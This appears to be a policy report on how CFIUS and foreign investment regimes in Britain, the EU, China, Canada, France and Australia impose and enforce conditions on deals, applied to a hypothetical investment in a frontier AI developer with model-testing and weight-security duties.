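| Noncompliance letter | The monitoring agencies | Four published examples; the total is secret |
| Remediation plan | The monitoring agencies, usually with the company | Common, but no public count |
| Fine | Every member of the committee | Nine published cases since 2018 |
| Reopened review | The committee, after finding that no other remedy is adequate | No known case after a breach |
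| Order to divest | The President | 11 prohibitions since 1990, apparently none for breaking a mitigation agreement |

The agencies use a noncompliance letter to tell a company that it has committed a violation. They may add that they will take no further action, or that they need more information before deciding on a penalty. CFIUS mostly uses these letters for first-time, accidental and limited violations that did not harm national security. If the company commits another violation, the earlier letter can count against it.

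In one published example, a company got only a letter after failing to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. A frontier developer that let an unauthorised person access its model weights might therefore get the same response, if it reported the incident quickly and nobody had copied anything.

The monitoring agencies can set a remediation plan without waiting for the rest of the committee. A company that breaks a negotiated plan can be fined for that too. After one serious violation, according to GAO, Defense Department officials had the company bring in an outside auditor and preserve its records while the agencies considered further action. In a case where someone copied model weights, such records would be the main evidence of what the thief took.

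CFIUS can also ask a court for an injunction, or require a company to file its future covered transactions for up to five years. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025), the committee had used only fines as of February 2025, although in one 2024 settlement a foreign buyer also agreed to sell its interest in a subsidiary. An injunction would suit the example deal, because a judge could order the developer to stop handing over untested models. But the developer could use the hearing to argue that CFIUS had no power to require the tests.

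Reopening the review removes the safe harbor that came with clearance. CFIUS could then impose new conditions or refer the deal to the President.

### Why fines are slow

Treasury officials told GAO that every CFIUS member must agree before the committee can impose a fine. The Treasury published penalty guidelines in 2022, listing factors such as the harm done and whether the company reported the breach itself. But GAO found no written process for reaching a decision. The guidelines set no deadlines for the steps, do not name the officials who must approve a fine, and do not explain how members should settle a disagreement. Agency officials told GAO that the lack of a process had strained their resources and delayed action against violations.

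The Treasury's draft procedures needed the committee's consensus too.

In the example deal, the need for consensus would give a reluctant department considerable influence. Commerce might want a large fine because its testers had missed their chance to examine a dangerous model. The State Department might worry about offending the fund's home government, and the Trade Representative might worry about a trade agreement with that government. Either could hold out for a smaller fine or a letter.

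Once the members agree, CFIUS sends the company a notice of penalty, and the company has 20 business days to ask for reconsideration. The committee then has another 20 business days to make a final decision. The two periods total about eight weeks, though the company and the committee can agree to extend either one or settle at any point.

### The maximum fine

The Treasury raised the maximum fines in a rule published in the Federal Register in November 2024. The new maximums for breaking an agreement apply only to agreements made on or after December 26, 2024.

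| Violation | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a material provision of a mitigation agreement | $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | The greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, and the value of the violator's interest in the US business at the time of the deal or at the time of the breach |
| A material misstatement or omission to CFIUS | $250,000 | $5 million |

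These limits apply to each violation. The change is large for small deals, since a company that broke an agreement over a $1 million investment can now be fined $5 million. The Treasury explained that some transactions were worth too little to allow an adequate penalty.

The change matters much less for the example deal, because the old rule would already have allowed a fine of $10 billion. The new formula could raise the fund's limit. If the developer's value grew from $200 billion to $1 trillion and the fund kept its 5%, its stake would be worth $50 billion, and it could be fined up to that amount. The developer's own limit would probably stay at $10 billion, because a company does not obviously hold an "interest" in itself.

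Only a breach of a "material" provision can lead to a fine of this kind. A developer might argue that notifying CAISI on time was a formality, so the agreement should name the clauses that both sides consider material. For agreements made since October 2018, the government does not have to prove intent or gross negligence, so even an accidental handover could lead to a fine.

The 2024 rule also allows fines for false or incomplete answers to questions about compliance, but only if officials ask in writing, set a deadline and state that the penalty rule applies. A monitoring agency should therefore ask the developer its important questions this way, including any about a suspected leak. The $5 million limit is small for a company worth $200 billion, but the parties can also lose their safe harbor for a material misstatement to a monitoring agency.

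### The public record

CFIUS describes nine fines on its website.

| Year | Violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports | $1 million |
| 2019 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data | $750,000 |
| 2023 | Failure, twice, to keep a notice of foreign ownership on a company website | $990,000 |
| 2023 | Missed deadline for selling a foreign stake | $200,000 |
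| 2023 | Missed deadline for selling a foreign stake, by a small company | $100,000 |
| 2024 | Unauthorised access to sensitive data at T-Mobile, and late reporting | $60 million |
| 2024 | Failure to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | $18 million |
| 2024 | Removal of a company's independent directors | $8.5 million |
| 2024 | Five misstatements in a filing, including forged documents | $1.25 million |
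| 2025 | None disclosed | – |

The fines total about $91 million, of which T-Mobile paid two-thirds. Their size does not depend simply on the harm done. CFIUS fined one company almost $1 million for a missing website notice, while the company that failed to protect restricted intellectual property received only a letter. CFIUS explained that the website violations had lasted a long time and involved managers, and that the company had not reported them. So a developer could reduce its risk considerably by reporting a breach early.

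The $18 million settlement is a useful model for an AI deal because it let CFIUS waive part of the fine if the parties completed the sale and other remedies. In the example deal, the committee could reduce a fine if the developer rebuilt its access controls by an agreed date.

The CFIUS website describes fewer penalties than the committee reported for 2023 and 2024. For 2023, CFIUS reported four penalties, twice as many as in its previous history of nearly 50 years, but the website describes three. The fourth may be T-Mobile's, since the company received its first notice of penalty that year. For 2024, CFIUS reported five penalties, four of them for breaking agreements, but the website describes only four. Those four already add up to $87.75 million, which matches Dechert's total of nearly $88 million for the year. CFIUS may have counted the $18 million settlement twice because it covered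 several parties, or it may have left a fine off its website.

CFIUS's annual report for 2025 mentions no fines. It records two formal findings of noncompliance, both about compulsory filing, and adds that "many instances of noncompliance do not result in a penalty". The law requires the report to describe any action to impose penalties, so the omission is fairly good evidence that CFIUS completed no such action that year.

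It is not proof, because CFIUS sometimes discloses fines late. In June 2023, Treasury officials told GAO that CFIUS had imposed new penalties that year, but by October it had still published only the fines from 2018 and 2019. The officials said they may delay publication to protect the companies' identities. CFIUS may also have sent notices of penalty in 2025 that it had not yet finalised.

A year without fines would still be a sharp change. In August 2024, the Treasury's Paul Rosen said CFIUS had "redoubled its resources and focus on enforcement and accountability", according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024). Site visits also fell by about half in 2025, so officials may have found fewer breaches.

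### T-Mobile

The mobile network T-Mobile signed a national security agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with its competitor Sprint. CFIUS was concerned about the merged company's foreign ownership. A material provision of the agreement required T-Mobile to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. The company also had to report incidents promptly.

CFIUS found that T-Mobile failed to take those measures between August 2020 and June 2021. The company also reported some incidents late, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate them and limit the harm. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security. T-Mobile said technical problems had affected a few of law enforcement agencies' requests for information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). Both accounts could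 be accurate, since even a few such requests might reveal whom the authorities were investigating.

The case moved slowly:

- **August 2020 to June 2021.** The violations took place.
- **2023.** CFIUS sent T-Mobile a first notice of penalty.
- **Early to mid-2024.** The two sides settled on $60 million.
- **August 14, 2024.** CFIUS had made the fine public, four years after the violations began and more than three years after they ended.

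This was the first time CFIUS had named a company it had fined. It could do so because T-Mobile had already disclosed the agreement.

The merger was worth more than $20 billion, so the fine was less than 0.3% of the maximum for a single violation. It was still more than three times as large as any other published fine. The case suggests that CFIUS will punish a large American company for weak data security, which is encouraging for a clause on model weights. But a similar delay would be a problem for AI, because a frontier developer might release several generations of models in four years. By the time the public learned of a breach, the stolen model could be obsolete or the damage long done.

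### Whether a fine would deter the developer

T-Mobile's $60 million fine equals 0.6% of the price of the example deal and 0.03% of the developer's value. Whether a fine that size would deter the developer depends on what it could gain from a breach and how likely it is to be caught.

Suppose the fund pays the developer $50 million for each month that it has a new model before the public does. The developer could skip CAISI's 30-day test, hand the model over a month sooner and earn an extra $50 million. The table shows the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that CFIUS discovers the breach and imposes it. The odds are assumptions, as no public data show how many breaches go undiscovered.

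| Chance of a fine | Expected cost if the fine is $18 million | If it is $60 million | If it is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 million | $6 million | $100 million |
| 25% | $4.5 million | $15 million | $250 million |
| 50% | $9 million | $30 million | $500 million |

With fines of the size CFIUS has imposed so far, skipping the test would be profitable at all three odds. Even a $60 million fine that was certain to be imposed would barely exceed the gain. If the developer paid it four years later and could earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime, the fine would be equivalent to only about $41 million today.

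The fine needed to cancel out the $50 million gain would be $200 million if the chance of being fined were 25%, or $500 million if it were 10%. Both amounts are far below the $10 billion maximum. The legal limit is therefore already high enough to deter a breach, and the obstacle is how CFIUS uses its power.

This calculation probably understates the deterrent. A breach could bring legal costs and closer inspection, and harm the developer's chances of winning government contracts. CFIUS could also fine the developer separately for each untested handover. If skipping the test gained the developer only $5 million, a 10% chance of a $60 million fine would outweigh the gain.

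An agency can improve the odds when it drafts the agreement. If a monitor has to approve every handover, a developer that skipped a test would have to deceive or bypass the monitor, and either would be easier to discover than the missed test alone. The agreement could also suspend the fund's early access for six months after any untested handover. At $50 million a month, that would cost the developer $300 million. Even a 25% chance of suspension would have an expected cost of $75 million, more than the gain from cheating. If the agreement let the monitoring agency order the suspension, the agency would not need the consensus that a fine requires.

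CFIUS regulations also let the parties agree on damages in advance, provided the amount reasonably reflects the possible harm to national security. For the example deal, the clause might read:

> The developer will pay $200 million for each version it gives the fund without a completed test. The monitoring agency may also suspend the fund's early access for up to six months.

The developer would probably object to the amount, and the agency would have to explain how it estimated the harm. But they would argue about this before the deal closed, while the developer still wanted clearance.

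### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

Forced divestment is a much stronger threat than any fine imposed so far. The best recent example involves a Chinese company's purchase of Jupiter Systems, an American maker of equipment that shows many video feeds on a wall of screens. The US military and operators of critical infrastructure use its products.

Suirui Group bought Jupiter in 2020 through a Hong Kong subsidiary without notifying CFIUS. The committee asked for a filing in 2024 and concluded that no conditions could resolve the risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. The order also immediately restricted access to Jupiter's private source code, computer systems and US sites, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explains.

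CFIUS extended the deadline twice, finally to February 3, 2026, PYMNTS reported. Suirui had not sold the company by then, and the Justice Department sued six days later. It was the government's first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under Section 721.

Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms, but argued that the order was invalid because CFIUS had given it only a summary of the unclassified evidence. The Justice Department replied that the trial court could not consider this defence. On May 26 the judge disagreed, ruling that companies may raise constitutional defences when the government tries to enforce an order. But the judge found that CFIUS had disclosed enough evidence and given Suirui a fair chance to respond.

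The court put Jupiter under the control of a receiver, an independent manager who answers to the judge, until the case or the sale was complete. The judge acknowledged that this might disrupt the business but noted that Suirui had had many opportunities to sell. The law firm Freshfields described the divestment as still incomplete in *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (July 2026).

The case shows that a court will enforce a presidential order against an owner that delays, though more than ten months passed between the order and the receivership. CFIUS imposed two of the 2023 fines on companies that missed deadlines for selling a foreign stake, though it accepted that the pandemic had made sales harder.

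Suirui did not break a mitigation agreement, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company broke one after CFIUS had cleared its deal. CFIUS would first have to reopen the review. It would also have to conclude that lesser remedies were inadequate, which would be difficult if it had never tried a large fine.

### Why divestment may punish the wrong company

In the example deal, an order to divest would apply to the fund. If the fund had to sell its $10 billion stake quickly and accepted a 20% discount, it would lose $2 billion. The developer would keep the $10 billion it had received for the shares, and a new investor would take the fund's place.

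This makes sense if the fund broke the agreement, for instance by copying a model during early access, but much less sense if the developer skipped a test. The developer would lose the fund's payments for early access and might find other foreign investors more cautious, but it could lose far less than the fund.

The sale would probably also end the safety duties, because the risk that justified testing would no longer exist once the fund had left. A developer that disliked the tests might even welcome the order.

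The threat could still affect the developer through the fund. A fund that might lose $2 billion would have a strong reason to demand compliance, but a 5% stake and a silent observer give it little power to do so. It could protect itself in the investment contract by requiring the developer to cover any loss from a forced sale that the developer caused. The developer would then pay for its own breach, and the government would not have to design a new penalty.

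For CFIUS, the most useful part of the Suirui order is the immediate limit on access. The fund could keep its shares but lose its early access and observer seat, which would remove most of the security risk at a much lower cost. A reopened review could also impose stricter duties on the developer. Both options would protect the models better than a long dispute over who owns 5% of the company.

### What confidentiality hides

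CFIUS must keep confidential what companies tell it, including the fact that they filed, with specific exceptions. The website therefore leaves most violators unnamed and gives little detail about their businesses. At the Treasury's request, GAO also removed the number of noncompliance letters and the details of the Treasury's internal enforcement process from its public report. CFIUS's 2023 annual report gave the number of fines but not the amounts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024).

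This secrecy weakens deterrence because other companies cannot learn much from each case. A frontier developer reading about the $18 million fine would not know how large the deal was or how much the parties had gained, so it could not tell whether CFIUS had been strict. Law firms and monitors that work on many agreements know more, but they must also keep it confidential.

Outsiders also cannot tell how well the system works. The absence of disclosed fines for 2025 could mean that companies mostly complied, that officials missed serious breaches, or that they found some and sent letters instead of imposing fines. To judge whether safety conditions protect AI models, a researcher would need to know at least how many violations occurred, how serious they were and how officials learned of them.

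There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A public account of how someone gained access to a developer's model weights could help others steal them. Companies may also be more willing to file voluntarily and report their own mistakes if they expect privacy. CFIUS continued to receive self-reports in 2025, though mainly about possible failures to file.

But the committee could publish more without exposing weaknesses. It could give yearly totals of letters and violations by type, and state each fine as a percentage of the deal's value. For a particular AI deal, the companies could agree in advance to limited publicity, because CFIUS may release information if the parties consent:

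> Within 90 days of the final decision, CFIUS may publish the name of the party at fault, the clause it broke and the amount of any fine. CFIUS will not publish test results or details of security weaknesses.

A developer planning a stock market listing would probably object, since bad publicity could cost it more than a $60 million fine. For the same reason, the clause might deter a breach better than the fine.

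## How other countries impose and enforce conditions

Other governments also attach conditions to investments, and some of their cases are better documented than CFIUS's. Britain must publish a notice of every order it makes, and Canada and France each publicly confronted a large company for breaking a promise it had made to get a deal approved. None of these cases involved AI safety duties, but they show how governments respond to broken promises.

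### Britain's National Security and Investment Act

Since January 2022, buyers have had to notify the British government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2021) currently limits the AI sector to companies that research AI or develop products using it for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't obviously fit any of these, but a frontier developer would probably still be covered if it trains models to find flaws in software.

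The UK government plans to change this definition so that the AI sector covers companies that create or modify AI systems and leaves out most companies that only use them, according to its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, which would have singled out frontier developers more clearly. The government had still not passed the legislation this change requires in late September, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

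If the developer in the example deal were British, the fund's 5% stake would be far below the level for compulsory notification. The government can call in smaller deals for review, but only if the investor gains material influence over the company's policy, which a silent observer probably would not have.

The fund's early access could be easier to review in Britain than in the United States, because the Act also covers assets, including software and technical information, and counts gaining the right to use an asset as acquiring it. The first deal the government blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Beijing company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester. The only deal it blocked in the latest reporting year also involved assets, held by the materials company Versarien. A British agency could therefore argue that early access to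 an unreleased model is reviewable even without an observer seat.

### What a British order can require

A final order is the British equivalent of a mitigation agreement, except that the government can impose it without the companies' signatures. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021) requires the minister to be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the acquisition creates a risk to national security, and to reasonably consider the order's terms "necessary and proportionate" to address it. A duty to test models before the fund gets them could meet this standard. A general duty to test every model for loss of human control would probably fail, as it would in the United States.

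Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to buyers from any country, including Britain, as Scott (2026) points out in *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021*. Suppose a British company wanted to buy an AI developer and publish the weights of a dangerous model that the developer had kept private. The risk would arise from the acquisition, so the government could arguably allow the purchase on condition that the weights stay private. CFIUS could not act against an American buyer with the same plan.

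This power over domestic buyers is in regular use. According to *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), five of the nine final orders in the latest year involved British acquirers, although some deals also had acquirers from other countries.

Several orders have conditions similar to the AI duties in the example deal. A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* (2026) describes one that restricts which technology a company may develop and with whom. This goes further than an access limit because it affects the company's own research. An AI version might stop a developer from building a military model with the fund. The 2022 order on the sale of Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services, required stronger controls against unauthorised access to sensitive information and technology. The closest equivalent to that requirement in the example deal is the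 security standard for model weights.

The law firm Katten (2026) also lists information security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data among typical conditions. None of these orders requires anyone to test an AI model. Britain would have a qualified tester, since its AI Security Institute does work similar to CAISI's.

The UK government must publish a notice of each final order, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). The notices summarize the conditions and can leave out sensitive details. But competitors and journalists can learn from them which company is bound and roughly what it must do, information that is secret for most CFIUS agreements.

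### Figures and penalties in Britain

The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) gives most of these figures, and Mitchell and colleagues give the last two.

| Year to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| Notifications reviewed | 1,220 |
| Deals called in for detailed review | 60 |
| Final orders | 9 |
| of which blocked the deal | 1 |
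| of which set conditions | 8 |
| Possible offences of completing a deal without approval | 42 |
| Penalties for those offences | 0 |

Britain set conditions on about one in 150 of the notifications it reviewed, while CFIUS cleared about one in 14 notices under an agreement or order. Britain's rate is lower mostly because compulsory notification brings in many harmless deals. The totals are closer, with eight conditional approvals in Britain and 15 in the United States.

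The maximum fine for a company is 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, according to Lester Aldridge's *A Matter of National Security* (2021). An acquirer with a turnover of £40 billion could therefore be fined up to £2 billion. Directors can also face criminal charges.

The British government has been reluctant to punish anyone. In the 42 cases of possible offences, it asked the companies to show that they had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Mitchell and colleagues wonder how long it will be before the government makes an example of someone. The 42 cases concern missing approvals, which are easy to prove. No fine or prosecution for breaking the terms of a final order appears to be public, so there is no evidence yet of how Britain would treat a developer that skipped a required test.

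Companies can challenge an order in court, but the first two to try lost. In the second case, the judges said they would give "great respect" to the minister's assessment of the risk and of a proportionate response, as quoted in Forsters' *2:nil*. The law firm thinks a challenge based on unfair procedure would be more likely to succeed than one based on the government's reasoning. The position in the United States after *Ralls* is similar.

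### The revised EU regulation

Each European Union member state reviews investments under its own law, and an EU regulation coordinates these reviews. The EU has no single body like CFIUS. EU negotiators agreed on a revised version of the regulation in December 2025, and the Council of the EU adopted it on June 8, 2026. It applies from January 17, 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

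The revised EU regulation requires every member state to screen investments in a common list of sectors. According to Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*, investors must get approval before completing deals in those sectors, which include the research or development of AI systems that meet certain criteria. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* describes the AI category as general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence, using definitions from the EU AI Act.

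The EU's new investment screening regulation would probably cover a developer whose models help armies plan operations, but it might not cover the developer of a chatbot with no military customers, even if the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Member states can close this gap because the regulation lets them keep or adopt rules broader than its minimum requirements, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

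The regulation also covers foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU. Otherwise the fund in the example deal could set up a company in Luxembourg and invest in a French developer as if it were European.

Each member state remains solely responsible for its own screening decisions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). So France or Germany, rather than the European Commission, would write and enforce any AI safety condition. If a developer had subsidiaries in both countries, the two governments could demand different tests of the same model. The revised rules should reduce such conflicts a little because, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), they improve information sharing on the outcomes of national reviews.

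The practical effect may be small at first, because all 27 EU member states already have screening laws. The last of these took effect in Cyprus in April 2026. For AI, the main change is that a developer's home government will have to include the most sensitive models in its screening.

### China and Manus

The clearest recent case of a government reviewing an AI company's deal comes from China. Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. That year it also closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let the company avoid US limits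 on investment in Chinese AI companies.

Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion. In spring 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. On August 11 Manus announced it would become independent again.

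Manus also told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase, to comply with rules in "specific parts of the world". It did not say which rules, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, called the outcome a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal.

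China wanted to stop an American company from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property, according to China Money Network. Press accounts do not appear to mention any safety tests or any conditions under which Meta could have kept Manus. The case is therefore a precedent for blocking an AI deal, but not much of one for attaching conditions to a deal.

The Manus case shows how far a government can extend its review if the parties still depend on that government. Manus was legally a Singapore company and its buyer, Meta, was American, so China would have had a weak claim under rules like those CFIUS applies to a "US business". Meta still complied with China's demands, although public accounts do not explain what pressure made it do so.

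The case also shows the limits of undoing an AI deal. Meta owned Manus for more than five months before it cut ties. Manus can delete user data from that period, but Meta's engineers will still know what they learned about how the agent works. The same problem would arise if a government ordered the fund in the example deal to sell its stake after months of early access. Conditions that apply before the first handover are therefore much more useful against this kind of risk than an order to divest.

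### U.S. Steel and Stelco in Canada

Long before U.S. Steel accepted a golden share, it had a dispute with the Canadian government over promises it made when it bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2007. Canadian law at the time required large foreign purchases to bring a "net benefit" to the country, so U.S. Steel gave the government binding undertakings on investment, research, production and jobs. The production and jobs undertakings ran for three years.

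When the financial crisis reduced demand for steel, U.S. Steel cut production in Canada. The industry minister sent the company a formal demand letter on May 5, 2009, asking it to keep its undertakings, according to the Government of Canada (2009). The minister was not satisfied with the reply, and in July the government took the company to court.

The government asked for fines of C$10,000 a day from November 1, 2008, according to Canadian Labour Reporter's *Case for breaking job promises dropped, $50-million investment pledged*. U.S. Steel challenged the law itself, arguing that such fines were in effect criminal punishment and that the process lacked the protections of a criminal trial. The challenge went through the courts for about two years, until the Supreme Court of Canada let the government's case continue in November 2011.

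By then the production and employment undertakings had expired more than a year earlier. The two sides settled on December 12, 2011, before any court had imposed a fine. U.S. Steel gave what the Government of Canada (2011) called "significant new and enhanced undertakings", and the government dropped its case. The company agreed to keep operating at both its Canadian sites until 2015 and to raise its promised investment by 25%, to C$250 million, according to a government statement in Parliament reproduced by openparliament.ca.

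The settlement brought C$50 million of extra investment, compared with the roughly C$7 million that a single daily fine would have raised from November 2008 until the production and employment undertakings expired. But it did not restore the production or jobs that Canada had lost. In October 2013 U.S. Steel announced that it would permanently stop making iron and steel at Hamilton, one of the two sites. It continued other work there, so its promise to "operate" at the site was evidently weaker than a promise to make steel there would have been.

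The undertakings were confidential. Less than three weeks before the settlement, an opposition member of Parliament introduced *Bill C-358* (House of Commons of Canada, 2011), which would have forced the government to publish them, but it did not become law. Workers in Hamilton therefore had to rely on the minister to decide whether the company had broken a promise about their jobs.

The legal delay is the most important lesson for AI. The settlement came 31 months after the demand letter, and much of that time was spent on whether the government had the power to impose fines at all. A frontier developer that disputed CFIUS's power to require tests could cause a similar delay, which would take up nearly all of a three-year testing duty.

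### General Electric and Alstom in France

France got a faster result from a simpler promise. When General Electric (GE) bought the energy business of the French company Alstom in 2015, it agreed to create 1,000 net new jobs in France by the end of 2018. Bloomberg's *GE Didn't Deliver on Jobs. Now, France Wants Up to $60 Million* reported that GE would have to pay €50,000 for each missing job.

GE warned the government in June 2018 that the target was out of reach. The finance ministry counted 323 new jobs by the end of April, but unions and local officials disputed even that number. In October GE's new chief executive, Larry Culp, told the finance minister that the company would pay €50 million if it missed the target, according to BusinessWorld's *GE to pay penalty if it falls short of French job pledges*. The ministry's final count was 25, because demand for gas turbines had been weak.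 Thomas (2019) reported for Reuters that the ministry announced the payment on February 5, 2019, five weeks after the deadline. The money went into a fund to support industry in the affected regions.

GE owed €50,000 for each of the 975 missing jobs, or about €49 million, and it paid roughly that much. France did not have to prove how much harm the missing jobs had caused or persuade a judge to choose an amount.

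But GE paid France instead of creating the jobs. The payment was about 0.4% of the roughly €12 billion GE had offered for the business, so GE could afford to miss the target. Less than four months later, it announced plans to cut about 1,000 jobs in France. If the fixed penalty for each breach is too low, a company can treat a duty as an optional expense.

The $200 million payment proposed for each untested handover in the example deal has the same design as the French penalty. However, it would be four times what the developer is assumed to gain by skipping a test, whereas GE may well have saved money by paying its penalty. The other safeguard is the suspension of early access, which the developer cannot avoid by paying.

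### Alinta's data conditions in Australia

The conditions Australia placed on the sale of the energy retailer Alinta are closer to an AI security duty, because they concerned access to data. A Hong Kong company bought Alinta in 2017. The government approved the purchase on the advice of its Foreign Investment Review Board, with conditions to protect Australian customers' data.

In March 2020 an investigation by the journalist Adele Ferguson for two newspapers and the ABC, the national broadcaster, suggested that those conditions had not been properly enforced. More than a million customers may have been affected. Ferguson says in *The Price of Power* that the reporting drew on documents and interviews with former Alinta employees. The public therefore learned of a possible breach only after nearly three years, and from journalists rather than the government.

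The Australian government does not appear to have imposed any penalty over Alinta. In January 2026 a court ordered two foreign investors to pay A$14 million for ignoring an order to sell their shares in Northern Minerals, a mining company. The Australian Treasury's *Foreign investors penalised for breach of Australian laws* (2026) called this the first case a Treasurer had brought under the foreign investment laws since 1975. That rules out an earlier court case over Alinta, though officials may have dealt with the company privately. Australia strengthened its enforcement powers from January 2021.

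The two Australian cases differ in what the government had to prove. Public records show whether an investor has sold its shares, but officials would have to inspect access logs and internal systems to determine whether a company has protected its customers' data. Checking compliance with a clause on model weights would pose the same problem.

Secrecy made outside checks harder in Australia too. Michael West Media's *A big fat 'No'* (2026) describes a former senator's attempt, begun in 2020, to see how the government had approved the sale of a baby food company to a Chinese buyer. The government lost its latest appeal against disclosure in July 2026. Alinta has since been sold again, as Power Technology's *Sembcorp acquires Alinta Energy* reports, so its 2017 conditions are unlikely to be tested now.

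### SoftBank and Arm

The Japanese investor SoftBank reportedly kept its promises after it bought Arm, a British chip designer, for about £24 billion in 2016. It had undertaken to at least double Arm's UK workforce within five years, with technical staff making up at least 70% of that workforce, and to keep the headquarters in Cambridge.

SoftBank gave these undertakings under the rules of the Takeover Panel, which supervises takeovers of British public companies, and not as part of a national security review. The Panel had introduced binding undertakings in 2015, partly because earlier bidders had made promises they could drop. In 2010, for example, the American food company Kraft said it would keep a Cadbury factory open but abandoned the plan within days of winning control, and the Panel could only criticise it.

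SoftBank's undertakings were easy to check. The main one set a numerical target with a starting figure and a date, so payroll records would show whether the company had met it. The terms were public, so employees and journalists could follow progress. SoftBank had to report to the Panel, which could appoint an independent supervisor and ask a court to enforce the undertakings.

SoftBank also had good commercial reasons to comply. It had bought Arm to expand it, and demand for chip designs was growing. The case would be stronger evidence for binding undertakings if SoftBank had wanted to cut jobs but kept them because of its promise. In March 2022, about six months after the five-year undertakings ended, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States.

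### What made promises enforceable

| Case | Main duty | Terms public? | Enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelco | Production and jobs for three years | No | Industry minister, through the courts | New promises, 31 months after the demand letter |
| Alstom | 1,000 net new jobs | Main terms | Finance ministry | €50 million paid, five weeks after the deadline |
| Alinta | Protecting customer data | No | Treasurer | No known penalty |
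| Arm | Doubling UK staff | Yes | Takeover Panel, with access to the courts | Reported as fulfilled |

Measurable duties seem to help most, but mainly by making a breach hard to deny. GE had a precise target and still missed it by 975 jobs. The three employment cases suggest that companies keep a promise when it suits their business, and that a measurable duty determines what happens when the promise no longer suits them. Four cases are too few to separate these effects, and Arm and Alstom also had the clearest published terms.

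The evaluation access duty in the example deal is closer to the jobs promises than to Alinta's data conditions, because a monitor can count how many versions the developer gave the fund and how many of those CAISI had tested first. A monitor can't check "appropriate security for model weights" by counting, which is another reason to name specific controls.

Publishing the conditions lets people outside the government notice a breach. In the example deal, the companies could publish the testing duty and its deadlines while keeping the results and security details confidential. An employee who knew that a model had gone to the fund early could then recognise the breach and report it.

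A named enforcer also matters, especially one that can act alone. One minister started the Stelco case, one ministry collected GE's payment, and the Australian Treasurer brought the Northern Minerals case. If the monitoring agency could suspend early access on its own, enforcement would be closer to this model than it is with CFIUS fines, which need the whole committee's consent.

Court access has a more mixed record. It gave Canada a way to put pressure on U.S. Steel and put the dispute on the public record, but the company also used the courts to delay until its main promises had run out. France got its money sooner because it had settled the amount in advance and GE chose not to fight. An AI agreement with a fixed term could reduce the value of delay:

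> If the monitoring agency gives written notice of a breach, the term of every testing duty stops running until the parties or a court resolve the dispute.

The duties would still apply in the meantime. The developer would probably ask for a limit on the extension, so that an agency could not use a weak accusation to prolong the tests for years. A reasonable compromise would be to cancel the extension if a court found no breach.

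## Comparing deal conditions with voluntary commitments and general AI rules

Conditions on a foreign investment bind one developer at a time. Governments can also seek safety measures from many developers at once, through joint public promises or through general rules for every developer above a certain size. The promises are public, so they are easier to study than CFIUS agreements. Companies have kept some of these promises far better than others. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now make some of the same measures compulsory, but neither law focuses on what a foreign investor receives before a model's release.

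### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Two of the promises resemble duties in the example deal. The companies said they would have staff and outsiders try to make their models do dangerous things, known as red-teaming, and would protect unreleased model weights. They offered no governance seats. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking compliance.

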